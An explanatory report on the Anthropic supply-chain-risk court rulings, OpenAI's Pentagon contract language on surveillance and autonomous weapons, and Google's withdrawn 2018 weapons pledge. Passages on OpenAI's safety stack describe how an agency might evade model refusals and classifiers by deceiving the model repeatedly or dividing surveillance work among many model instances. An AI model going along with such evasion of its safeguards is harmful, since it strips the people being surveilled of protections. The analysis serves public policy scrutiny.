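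The government argued that no speech connected with a contract negotiation is protected. Lin disagreed, citing Supreme Court rulings that contract negotiations can raise matters of great public concern. The government did not contest the penalties' deterrent effect. Lin relied mainly on officials' words to establish the motive. Hegseth's post of 27 February attacked Anthropic's "rhetoric" and "ideology". Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks with the company, wrote in his memo that its risk level rose partly because of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

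The government then had to prove that it would have imposed the same penalties if Anthropic had refused its terms in private. Lin found that it had not proved this. The department had accepted the two restrictions for two years, and nobody there had recorded any concern about Anthropic's trustworthiness until the dispute became public. The government's lawyers had also written that Anthropic might secretly alter a model regardless of what its contract allowed. Lin took this as a concession that signing the contract would not have prevented the penalties.

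Courts give the government more latitude when it acts as an employer or a customer, balancing its practical needs against the speaker's rights. Lin held that this lenient test did not apply because a government-wide ban and a boycott by private firms went far beyond ending a contract. She saw both as an attempt to make a public example of Anthropic, and added that Anthropic would have won under the lenient test too. At the hearing, she had asked whether the government could cancel a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, and its lawyer declined to answer yes or no.

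Anthropic also won on due process. Damage to a company's reputation is not enough for such a claim, but Anthropic had also lost its legal right to compete for federal work. Lin saw no emergency that justified acting without warning. A warning could have changed the outcome, because Michael's main fear, that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation, rested on a technical misunderstanding that the company could easily have corrected. Lin relied on a D.C. Circuit ruling issued nine days earlier, which required the government to hear from the Chinese company Hesai before labelling it a "Chinese military company", unless the government could show a particular need for urgency.

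Lin concluded that Anthropic did not meet the definition in section 3252, which she read as aimed at covert acts and hacks, because the company had stated its terms openly. The government argued that a company this hostile might turn to sabotage if it did not get its way, but Lin found no evidence for this. She said many software vendors could put something harmful in an update, and Anthropic differed only in having asked questions and publicly explained its refusal. She reasoned that if the secretary could apply the label to any supplier he found too arrogant to trust, the limits Congress had placed on him would be meaningless.

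The department had also skipped steps. Hegseth declared that no milder measure was available, but Lin found no sign that anyone had considered one. Hegseth's six identical letters to congressional committees did not discuss any. The risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the same time.

The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make decisions, requires them to give genuine reasons. Lin thought the department's reasons were probably a pretext. Michael produced his memo one business day after Hegseth had publicly ordered the designation, and the department's account of the danger changed during the lawsuit. The government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic. Its lawyers asked Lin to assume that Hegseth could not have meant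 what he wrote, because he had no power to order it. She declined, since he had never withdrawn the ban and the department could enforce it by quietly refusing to hire firms that ignored it.

Anthropic lost its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. Lin found that the company had only mentioned a few procurement laws in passing and had not shown that the president lacked any authority of his own to issue the order. Anthropic also claimed that individual agencies had imposed sanctions without legal authority. It won this claim against nine agencies, including the Departments of War, State and the Treasury. It lost against five others, including NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, because they had not clearly made a final decision, and against several bodies that had done nothing.

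Lin ruled that she would set aside the designation and Hegseth's order and permanently bar the agencies from carrying out the president's directive. She refused the government's request to delay the injunction for a week. But the judgment did not require the department to accept the two restrictions. The department could still end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means and choose another supplier, which Anthropic did not dispute.

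### Why the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion of 25 September, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. Both had signalled their view at the argument in May, when Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

The majority based its ruling on the words "any person" and "manipulate" in section 4713. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that, under the majority's reading, a supplier creates a supply chain risk if it might manipulate a product to deny the government some of its functions, even without a bad motive. Katsas was willing to assume that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

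According to the D.C. Circuit's opinion, Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude that stop it from performing certain tasks. Katsas noted that the restrictions had blocked requests from government users more than once. He also cited the dispute over the January military raid in Venezuela, which had left the department unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

Lin had considered similar evidence and thought it weak. That evidence was the commercial model's refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and the question about the raid. Katsas gave more weight to the department's doubts about the future than to how these incidents ended. That is a reasonable way to judge risk, but a refusal by the commercial model is weak evidence of how Claude Gov would behave.

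Anthropic told both courts that it had no way to switch off or alter a model after delivery. Katsas replied that the company still shapes each new version through training, and that the department cannot rely on AI systems "trapped in amber". Lin had accepted that a future model might be different, but she thought the danger manageable because the department tests every model and decides when to install it. The judges agreed on most of the technical facts but disagreed about how much the department's own tests would protect it.

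The 2018 law also requires an agency head to find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Katsas accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" and avoid the delay and expense of studying every use of Claude by each contractor. Hegseth had also postponed the required notice by claiming urgency. The majority held that even if he was wrong to do so, the error did no harm, because Anthropic had since tried and failed to change his mind. The department sent the company its supporting documents on 19 March, Anthropic responded, and Hegseth refused to reconsider on 3 June.

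That assumes Hegseth would have been just as hard to persuade before he announced the decision, attacked the company in public and defended himself in two courts. Lin had refused to make the same assumption about the section 3252 designation. On the constitutional claim, Katsas held that the need to act quickly allowed the department to act first and hear Anthropic afterwards.

The majority also rejected the free-speech claim, in a passage that Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces. Katsas agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy and that the exclusion harmed the company, but he saw no causal connection between the advocacy and the exclusion. The department had given Anthropic a large contract in 2025 even though the company had campaigned for AI safety since its founding. It kept negotiating after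 Amodei published his essay on the abuse of AI in January 2026, and it acted only after Anthropic rejected "all lawful uses". Katsas gave little weight to Hegseth's insults and noted that in the same post Hegseth called the company's conduct a lesson in "how not to do business" with the Pentagon.

Katsas and Lin drew opposite conclusions from largely the same events. Hegseth's ultimatum of 24 February supports Katsas on motive, because it would have let Anthropic avoid the designation by signing, without requiring it to stop criticising the government. But the ultimatum is hard to reconcile with the warnings of sabotage, since a supplier that might secretly corrupt its software doesn't become safe by signing a contract. Katsas's reading of the statute avoids this problem because it treats the restrictions themselves as the risk.

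The courts also judged different measures. Lin had to consider a permanent ban across the government and a boycott of Anthropic by private firms, and a disagreement over one Pentagon contract does not easily explain either. Katsas had to consider only the exclusion from the department's supply chain. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute.

### Judge Henderson's dissent and the request for a rehearing

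Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson would have ruled for Anthropic on the statute alone. She argued that a general word in a list takes its meaning from the words around it. In section 4713, "manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so she read it as covering only deliberate subversion and deception. Her reading excludes a contractor that openly enforces limits on the use of its product, even if the government dislikes those limits. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

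Henderson did not need to consider the First Amendment, as Reason notes, because she had decided that the statute did not authorise the exclusion. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse probably left out a "not" when it wrote in its case summary that she thought Anthropic did fall within the definition, since that contradicts her reasoning.

Congress could have copied the older definition into the 2018 law. Instead, it replaced "adversary" with "any person" and "subvert" with "manipulate". Those changes support Katsas's reading. But "any person" widens only the group of people who might cause harm, and it doesn't follow that Congress also meant to include open commercial terms. If it did, the definition could cover ordinary products, since many suppliers design their software to refuse some uses. In the Lawfare article *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Kevin Frazier (2026)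 sides with Henderson and argues that the majority relied on a dictionary where Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required, and that the ruling conflicts with Lin's judgment and with earlier Supreme Court and D.C. Circuit decisions.

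The petition was still pending in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The section 4713 designation remains in force unless the full court takes the case or the Supreme Court intervenes.

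Lin's judgment in San Francisco will keep protecting Anthropic from the other penalties unless a higher court overturns it. The parties had agreed to pause the government's appeal against her March injunction until the D.C. Circuit ruled, which it did in September. Bot Mutiny reported that WIRED expects years of appeals in both cases.

### The arguments from outside the two parties

Fifteen groups of outsiders filed briefs for Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, and one person, Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, filed for the government. In a statement on Lin's ruling, Thayer accepted that the government cannot end judicial review by invoking national security, and that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. But Thayer thought Lin gave too little weight to what the department must be able to demand from a supplier whose AI is critical to its missions.

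This is a good reason for the department to buy from somebody else, but the department needs a further argument to justify a label that also keeps Anthropic out of other companies' defence work. The government argued in Lin's court that ordinary procurement powers would not deal with the risk from Anthropic as a subcontractor. An army that drops a supplier may indeed still find its software in a product it buys from another firm. Lin replied that Michael's memo had never mentioned this problem, and that existing rules already seemed to let the government keep excluded firms out of many subcontracts. Lawfare similarly argues that the government needs no extraordinary powers "to break up with a vendor".

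The civil liberties groups that supported Anthropic often disagree on other issues. The American Civil Liberties Union filed a brief with the Center for Democracy and Technology. A second brief came from a coalition that included the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the libertarian Cato Institute. Both briefs supported a petition that accused the department of using a security law to punish a company for its views. In San Francisco, 38 employees of major AI companies told Lin that the penalties would discourage debate among the people who best understand how AI could be misused.

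Trade associations were more worried about the effect on other contractors. They told Lin that the penalties had led to terminated contracts, frozen partnerships and a "compliance crisis" for firms that had built Claude into their products. They also feared that the government could treat their own members the same way, without findings or a hearing. The Computer and Communications Industry Association was one of the trade groups that supported Anthropic in Washington. Its *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) objects that the September ruling widens the conduct that counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain where they stand.

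After the ruling, lawyers at the firm Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A contractor that stopped entirely would give up Claude even for work unrelated to the military, which would come close to the boycott that Hegseth had no power to order.

### What a refusal can cost a developer

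Neither ruling makes a developer's usage limits binding on the government. Anthropic did not ask either court to decide whether mass surveillance or autonomous weapons are lawful, and neither court barred the department from using them.

The rulings differ on what a company can lose by refusing the government's terms. Under Lin's reasoning, it can lose the contract, but the government may not use its refusal as grounds to treat it as an enemy or drive away its private customers. Under Katsas's, it can also lose the chance to work on other firms' defence contracts, which may be worth far more. Anthropic estimated that the full set of penalties would eliminate between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. A smaller company might accept "all lawful uses" rather than take that risk.

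Katsas's reasoning also affects limits that a developer builds into the model, because the majority treated Anthropic's ability to train refusals into Claude as part of the security risk. OpenAI and other developers also train their models to refuse some requests. The secretary does not have to designate them, and he has no reason to while he is satisfied with their terms. But a later disagreement could give him one, and he would not need to show that the developer meant harm.

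Hegseth's successors can also choose which law to use. Lin reads section 3252 as requiring some ground to suspect covert sabotage. A secretary who has none can act under section 4713 alone, as long as the September ruling stands. The First Amendment would still apply, but Lin found retaliation largely because officials had put their anger at Anthropic in writing. A secretary who wrote only about contract terms would be much harder to challenge.

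## OpenAI's contract with the Department of War

OpenAI accepted the "all lawful uses" terms that Anthropic had refused, but announced that it had secured three limits. The department would not use OpenAI's models to conduct mass domestic surveillance, direct autonomous weapons, or make high-stakes automated decisions such as those in a "social credit" system. OpenAI has published only a few sentences of the contract, and most of them forbid only what the law or the department's own policies already forbid.

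Emil Michael, who was still in talks with Anthropic, telephoned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on Wednesday 25 February 2026. The two sides had a rough framework within a day, according to New York Times reporting that Understanding AI summarises, and signed a deal that Friday. It extended a summer 2025 agreement, worth up to $200 million, to the department's classified networks.

OpenAI published excerpts from the contract on the Saturday, and users and employees protested. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) cites early reports that ChatGPT app uninstalls rose by nearly 300 percent. Axios' *Scoop* reports that Altman admitted the rushed announcement "looked opportunistic and sloppy" and asked Michael to rework the surveillance terms. OpenAI published two more sentences on Monday 2 March.

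### The February clauses

The first clause permits "all lawful purposes". Any use must also be consistent with "operational requirements", which the department sets, and with "well-established safety and oversight protocols". Only that last phrase could restrict a lawful use, and the excerpts do not identify the protocols. Lawyers could argue over whether they include OpenAI's own safeguards, as the company might claim, or mean the military's existing procedures, as the department might claim.

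The weapons clause bars the model from directing autonomous weapons on its own "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". American law does not ban fully autonomous weapons, as Understanding AI points out, citing the former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz. The main policy is Directive 3000.09, which the department can rewrite. The clause has no effect where no rule requires human control, but OpenAI's public promise makes no such exception. The contract also requires rigorous testing of autonomous systems before deployment, as the directive already does.

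The clause on high-stakes decisions likewise bars the model only from taking over decisions that existing rules reserve for a human. If no rule required an officer to approve an automated ranking of soldiers for security investigations, for example, the clause would allow the ranking without approval.

A longer clause on intelligence work requires any handling of "private information" to comply with the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches, and with the National Security Act of 1947 and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978. It must also comply with Executive Order 12333, the president's standing rules for intelligence agencies, and with department directives that require a foreign intelligence purpose. The department already had to obey all of these, and all were in force when the NSA was secretly collecting millions of Americans' phone records.

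The clause then bans "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, "as consistent with these authorities". EFF asks what "unconstrained" means and who decides. If "unconstrained" is read narrowly, an agency could monitor anyone as long as it followed some rule. A final sentence bars the model's use in domestic law enforcement except where the law allows it, and cites the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of the army as police.

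Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee, called the contract's guardrails "not really operative except as window dressing". That is slightly too harsh, because a clause that repeats the law gives the company its own grounds to complain and a reason to stop supplying the model if the department breaks that law. But such a clause doesn't help with Anthropic's main worry, surveillance that the law permits.

### The March additions

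The first new sentence bars the department, "consistent with applicable laws", from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of US persons and nationals. In surveillance law, "US persons" are mainly citizens and permanent residents, so someone living in the country on a work visa may have no protection. The sentence does not include the word "mass", so on its face it protects even a single American.

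The opening phrase is ambiguous. It may mean that the ban is consistent with existing law, in which case the ban also covers surveillance that would otherwise be legal. Or it may mean that existing law defines the ban, so the sentence adds no limits beyond existing law. EFF expects the government to prefer the second reading, because the government has rarely thought that complying with the law prevents it from watching Americans.

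In the second sentence, the department "understands" the ban to rule out any intentional "tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including by buying or using "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". Buying and analysing such data is otherwise legal, as Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology confirms in Nolan's *OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026), so this is the only published passage that clearly forbids something the law allows.

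The second sentence also supports the broader reading of the first. If the ban covered only illegal surveillance, mentioning purchased data would serve little purpose, and courts usually try to give every phrase in a contract some effect. But the second sentence records what the department "understands" instead of plainly prohibiting anything, and the excerpts define none of its main terms. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, told The Intercept that "surveillance" doesn't cover the activities people fear most. He doubted that the Pentagon would apply the word to a model that compiles dossiers on private citizens from government and commercial databases. Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, but readers can easily check his point about the missing definitions against the text.

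The department's motives are also unclear. On the Friday when its talks with Anthropic collapsed, it still wanted to use Claude to analyse bulk data collected from Americans, according to a report in The Atlantic cited by Understanding AI. Three days later it accepted wording that seems to rule this out. It may have dropped the demand or may read the new wording narrowly. A Pentagon official told Axios that the additions proved the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place".

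### The two versions applied to purchased location data

Suppose a military agency buys a year of location records from two million phones in the United States. The records carry a code for each phone instead of a name. An analyst asks the model to find the address where each phone is kept overnight, match it to a name, and list the clinics, churches and political meetings the owner visited.

Under the February wording, the agency's lawyers would have three possible defences, any one of which would be enough. They could deny that the records are "private information", since anyone can buy them. Axios judged that the original wording left location, browsing and financial data from brokers "up for grabs" for this reason. They could argue that the monitoring was not "unconstrained", because the agency had rules about who could search the records and how long to keep them. They could also say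 that the listed laws permit the practice. The Defense Intelligence Agency took that position in an internal memo, which concluded that it needed no warrant to buy or use such data for intelligence purposes.

The March wording defeats the first two defences. The agency bought the records, so they are "commercially acquired", and a trail that ends at one person's home every night is surely "identifiable" even without a name. The new sentences do not use the word "unconstrained", so the agency's internal rules would not excuse the request. The agency would also struggle to call the surveillance unintentional, because its analyst had asked for profiles of Americans. It could still rely on the phrase "consistent with applicable laws", or claim that a single search is not "tracking" or "monitoring" because those words imply watching somebody over time. Both arguments look weak because the contract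 expressly mentions purchased data and the records cover a whole year, but a court could accept one of them.

Suppose the agency buys records from phones around the world to investigate a foreign arms dealer. It asks the model to profile everyone who came near the dealer's associates, and the results include thousands of Americans. The agency would say that its purpose was foreign and that it included the Americans only incidentally. EFF notes that the government has used this argument for years to defend programmes that sweep up Americans' communications. A former Pentagon official who had worked on military AI told The Intercept that the word "intentional" was a "get out of jail free card".

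The February wording would not have stopped this request either. A harder dispute would arise if an analyst later searched the stored profiles for an American by name. The agency could argue that it had collected the profile incidentally, and OpenAI could argue that the new search was deliberate. The published text does not settle who would be right.

### Whether the contract fixes today's law

Most of the clauses refer to existing rules, so their value depends on what happens when those rules change. OpenAI maintains that the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", and that the department must therefore keep to the current standard even if the rules are later loosened.

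Some of the excerpts support this claim better than others. The contract cites Directive 3000.09 with its date, 25 January 2023, which suggests the parties had that version in mind. It cites the surveillance statutes only by the year Congress passed them, although Congress has amended the 1978 act many times. Other passages refer, without a date, to "applicable" law or to what "Department policy" requires. Jain told Nolan that nothing OpenAI had released would prevent the department from changing its policies.

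OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, Katrina Mulligan, said that the company intended "all lawful use" to mean uses that were lawful when the contract was signed. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* replies that contract law does not usually work this way and that a court would be unlikely to enforce the phrase as OpenAI intended. Clear wording could tie the standard to the law at the time of signing, but OpenAI has not published any such wording.

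If OpenAI is right, the weapons clause becomes more useful, because the department would have to apply the 2023 version of its directive to OpenAI's models even if it later rewrote the directive. This would strengthen the surveillance clause less, because the law already lets agencies buy data.

### Cloud deployment, the safety stack and termination

OpenAI relies on its deployment method as well as the contract's wording. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon needs a model running on the weapon itself, so deploying only in the cloud rules out such weapons, whatever the contract permits.

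Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher, gives a technical reason to believe this. The main attraction of an autonomous drone is that it keeps working when an enemy jams its radio link, which a drone that depends on a distant data centre cannot do. He also thinks a general-purpose model is very poorly suited to steering a weapon. Understanding AI agrees that today's frontier models need too much computing power to run on a drone and are not built for accurate real-time targeting.

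The cloud therefore protects against one kind of weapon, at least for now. It does not stop a model from recommending targets to people. Barak thinks OpenAI's models may eventually do this, but he wants extensive testing first. Nor does the cloud protect against surveillance, because data on millions of people would be analysed in a data centre anyway.

OpenAI relies on its safety stack to guard against surveillance. The company says it can update the stack's classifiers and independently verify that nobody crosses its red lines. Engineers with security clearances will work with the department, and cleared safety researchers will help improve the system. If this description is accurate, OpenAI has far more control over its system than Anthropic had over Claude Gov.

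The department said it feared that Anthropic could disable a model during an operation. OpenAI may have something close to that power, because a company that can update a classifier can also make it block requests the military has come to rely on. The department signed with OpenAI anyway. The blogger Zvi (thezvi) suggests in *Secretary of War Tweets That Anthropic is Now a Supply Chain Risk* that it did so because the two sides trust each other and the contract's terms "ultimately don't matter". On this view, the department trusts OpenAI not to trip the safety mechanisms unexpectedly, and OpenAI trusts the department not to do anything too illegal.

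If that trust failed, OpenAI says it could terminate the contract, "as with any contract". Government contracts generally do not give sellers that right, but this one may. Poulson writes in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that the 2025 award was an "other transaction agreement", a flexible arrangement outside the normal procurement rules. The parties could have agreed on broader termination rights, but OpenAI has not published the relevant clause.

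Even with a clear right to end the contract, OpenAI would have to discover a breach and be confident that a court would agree one had occurred. The contract's vague terms make ending it risky. A company that cut off the military and then lost in court might owe heavy damages, and it would have given the department the kind of grievance that led to Anthropic's exclusion.

### For and against technical enforcement

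In Windows on Theory, Barak writes that he thinks critics have focused too much on "legalese". He thinks the contract matters because it records a shared understanding of what the department will and will not do with the models, and that carrying out this understanding matters more than its exact wording. He places much of his hope in the safety stack and the large number of requests that mass surveillance requires. An analyst could get one profile by tricking the model once, but to profile a population, the agency would have to keep deceiving the model on a large scale without anyone noticing.

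Barak wants companies to treat mass surveillance as they treat the risk that their models will help someone build a biological weapon or attack a computer network. They would design tests for it, measure how well their safeguards work, and publish as much of the process as secrecy allows. They could also use AI to review far more activity than human inspectors can. Barak would start with the least sensitive work, and he was glad that the deal excluded the intelligence agencies, whose work is the most sensitive.

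He thinks the contract provides the necessary conditions for success, but that it is too soon to know whether they are sufficient. He is confident that researchers can solve the problem given enough time, but less confident that they will have it.

One objection is that surveillance consists of ordinary tasks. A request for a nerve agent recipe is suspicious by itself, but a request to match an address to a name could come from a recruiting office. Understanding AI points out that an agency would naturally divide a large programme among many copies of a model, and each copy might have too little context to recognise it.

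A safeguard that tracks patterns of use could do better. It might detect that one office had matched two million addresses in a week, even if every request looked harmless. But it would need records across many users and sessions, and someone would have to find out what the office was doing. OpenAI has not explained whether the department lets it keep such records on a classified network. Barak's argument from scale is persuasive if OpenAI can keep them, but much weaker if it has to judge each request separately.

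The cleared engineers could supply some of the missing context, but there are few of them in a department that, according to The Intercept, has more than two million service members and nearly 800,000 civilian employees. An engineer who exposed a classified surveillance programme could lose their career and be prosecuted. Even one who reported it only to cleared colleagues at OpenAI would need the company to act, and the company could not easily explain its reasons in public.

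Altman told employees that Hegseth would have ultimate authority over how the department uses the technology, according to a CNBC report that The Intercept cites. A safety stack could still refuse some requests, but it is unclear whether a refusal would stand if Hegseth objected. EFF argues that "secret agreements and technical assurances have never been enough" to restrain surveillance agencies, and wants enforceable legal limits. It adds that the public should not have to depend on a handful of executives and Pentagon officials to protect its civil liberties.

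### The contract records released in September

Outsiders cannot resolve these questions because OpenAI has refused to release the full contract. Mulligan first promised a "more comprehensive explanation" of its terms, then told a critic on X, "I do not agree that I'm obligated to share contract language with you." She had also assured the public that the Pentagon has no legal authority to analyse commercial data at scale, but Senator Ron Wyden told The Intercept that the Pentagon has bought and analysed such data for years. Her mistake matters both because she was a key figure in the negotiations and because it concerned the practice that the February wording failed to cover.

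In September 2026 The Intercept, which is suing OpenAI over copyright, obtained more than 400 pages of contract documents through a freedom of information lawsuit. Its *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes an amendment dated 27 February that allows OpenAI's engineers to work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands. This partly confirms OpenAI's account, since the engineers are in the contract. But the clause assigns them to help government staff install and use the system, and the published part does not mention looking for abuses. The government completely blacked out the amendment's "System Oversight" section.

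An updated version of the 2025 contract also raised doubts about the safety stack. It described "OpenAI Mission Models" for national security work that would "have minimal refusal rates", according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). A separate document, which both parties signed on 6 February, indicated that OpenAI had agreed to a version with the same number.

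OpenAI replied that the document was an earlier draft, that the company had rejected the wording, and that the final contract did not contain it. The Intercept had asked only for signed contracts, and nothing it received was labelled "draft". A Justice Department lawyer at first confirmed that the document was the signed version, withdrew that hours later, and eventually said that it was not final. The lawyer promised the correct document but could not say when it would arrive. The 27 February amendment has a section with the same heading, but the government blacked out its text.

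OpenAI's explanation may well be true, since officials do sometimes release the wrong file, but it also confirms that the department proposed the wording. The department may have had uses other than surveillance in mind. For example, the consumer version of ChatGPT refuses to help plan drone strikes, and a military customer has obvious reasons to want a model that will. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, took the phrase to mean "little or no safeguards". Either way, the department wanted the model to refuse less often, and OpenAI presents those refusals as a main protection for the public.

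### The exclusion of the NSA

OpenAI announced a further limit on 2 March. The department had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services, and any work for them would need a new agreement. Noam Brown welcomed the new terms, saying in a statement quoted by TechRadar that the original wording had left "legitimate questions unanswered" about new forms of legal surveillance. He thought Congress should close the gaps in surveillance law before intelligence agencies got access. The exclusion could keep those agencies from using OpenAI's services until Congress acted, provided it was binding and lasted long enough.

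The exclusion of intelligence agencies such as the NSA is not among the contract clauses OpenAI has published. Carson told The Intercept he did not believe the contract contained it, because it would keep OpenAI's tools from the agencies that analyse intelligence for the war with Iran. Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer, thought a genuine exclusion would appear in the contract itself. OpenAI restated its three red lines to The Intercept in September and said its signed agreement reflected them, but that statement did not mention the NSA.

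People at OpenAI have also described the exclusion differently. Altman and Barak described it as a list of agencies, and Barak included the Defense Intelligence Agency. Nolan reports that Mulligan told Brown the contract does not cover work under Title 50, the part of American law that governs most intelligence gathering and covert action. The Defense Intelligence Agency does some of its work under Title 50 and some under Title 10, which governs military operations. If the exclusion covers only Title 50, the Defense Intelligence Agency, which bought Americans' location data, could still use OpenAI's models for its other work. Jain said that such an exclusion would narrow the permitted uses but "doesn't solve the problem".

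Military cyber units can be closely tied to the intelligence agencies that OpenAI excluded. Poulson found that when OpenAI announced the exclusion, it already had a $3.5 million contract to provide AI training to US Cyber Command. The contract did not break OpenAI's promise, because Cyber Command is not an intelligence agency. But the same officer can lead both Cyber Command and the NSA, as Paul Nakasone, now on OpenAI's board, once did. Few people noticed the contract, partly because the government's main public spending site does not list this type of agreement.

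OpenAI's leaders promised to publicly announce any change to the exclusion, according to Windows on Theory. Mulligan has said that she would want to work with the NSA "if the right safeguards were in place", without specifying them. No agreement between OpenAI and the NSA had become public by early December 2026, and Congress had not passed the law that Brown wanted in place first.

In April, OpenAI began briefing members of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, so that they could apply to use its cybersecurity model, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026). It has also opened versions of its models with fewer guardrails to vetted federal, state and local agencies for cyber work, KEYT reported. Neither report shows that the NSA uses the models.

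In late August a top NSA official said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The NSA has a key role in a new voluntary programme in which the government tests companies' models, but the agency's deputy director did not name the participants. OpenAI could let the NSA test a model without letting the agency use its models for intelligence work, and might not regard such testing as a change it had promised to announce.

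In March the department also promised a working group of AI developers, cloud companies and its own policy and operational staff. OpenAI expected the group to be an important forum for discussing new capabilities and privacy. By early December neither side had publicly reported a meeting. In May the department announced in *Classified Networks AI Agreements* that eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, had agreed to put their technology on classified networks. OpenAI had asked the department to offer every AI developer the same terms it gave OpenAI. In September The Intercept was still waiting for the other companies' classified agreements, which would show whether any of them had accepted the ban on surveillance with purchased data.

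## Google's pledge against weapons work and its withdrawal

In 2018, after thousands of its employees protested against a military project, Google publicly pledged not to develop AI for use in weapons. It withdrew the pledge in February 2025, and was one of the eight companies in the Pentagon's announcement of May 2026. No law or customer had required the pledge, so its history is a good test of how long a company will keep a limit it has set for itself.

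### Project Maven and the protest of 2018

In April 2017 Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, set up a team, later known as Project Maven, to bring machine learning into military intelligence. Analysts had millions of hours of video to review and could not keep up. Under the Department of Defense's founding memo, the team's first task was to build software that detected and classified objects in aerial video from the campaign against Islamic State and alerted an analyst.

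The software had to recognise 38 classes of object, and people had to label large numbers of images by hand to train it. Colonel Drew Cukor, who led the team, hoped one analyst would eventually do the work of two or three. In the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End*, Cukor said AI would not select targets in combat "any time soon". He also said the department could build such a system only with commercial partners, and Google became one of them.

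Google's employees were not reassured, and by early April 2018 more than 3,100 had signed a letter to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive. The New York Times noted that the software could improve the targeting of drone strikes. The newspaper's point is compatible with what Cukor said, because marking a vehicle on a screen helps the person deciding whether to bomb it but leaves the decision to them.

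The signatories, who soon numbered over 4,000, wanted Google to cancel Maven and adopt a policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* (2018). The Software Ethics Casebook quotes them as writing, "We cannot outsource the moral responsibility of our technologies to third parties." About a dozen employees resigned the following month, according to Digital Trends' *Google reportedly plans to end involvement with Project Maven*.

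In June Google confirmed that it would not renew the contract, and days later it published AI principles, according to CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*. The protesters had won a good deal in two months, much faster than a legislature usually acts. But Google did not cancel the contract early, and its new policy did not ban all warfare technology.

### What the principles excluded

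Google undertook not to design or deploy AI in four areas:

- technology likely to cause "overall harm", although Google would proceed if it believed that the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks"
- weapons, and any other technology whose "principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people"
- technology that gathers or uses information for "surveillance violating internationally accepted norms"
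- technology "whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights"

Google also said that it would keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

Peter Asaro, a media scholar who had campaigned against Google's military work, called the weapons pledge "really strong" but thought the surveillance pledge left too much room. "Who and what dictates the norm?" he asked in Stanford CIS's *Google just released a set of ethical principles*. The weapons pledge also had a gap, because it depended on a technology's principal purpose. Injury is not the principal purpose of a general-purpose model that drafts emails and can also help plan an air strike, so Google might have been able to put its Gemini models on classified networks without breaking the 2018 wording.

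The principles also listed factors that Google would consider when judging a possible use, including whether the technology was "unique or more generally available" and whether Google was supplying a general-purpose tool or building something to order. Google thus left itself room from the start to be more lenient when a customer could buy much the same thing elsewhere.

Pichai called the principles "concrete standards" that would govern business decisions, but Google alone judged whether it met them. Google also announced its "willingness to adapt" its approach over time. The employees who had pressed for a policy had no contractual right to stop the company from changing it.

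### The removal in February 2025

Google removed the list of exclusions on 4 February 2025. When the news agency AFP asked about the change, a spokesperson referred the agency to a blog post that did not mention the old promises, according to Fortune (2025). The post, Google's *Responsible AI*, was written by James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis, who heads the company's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind.

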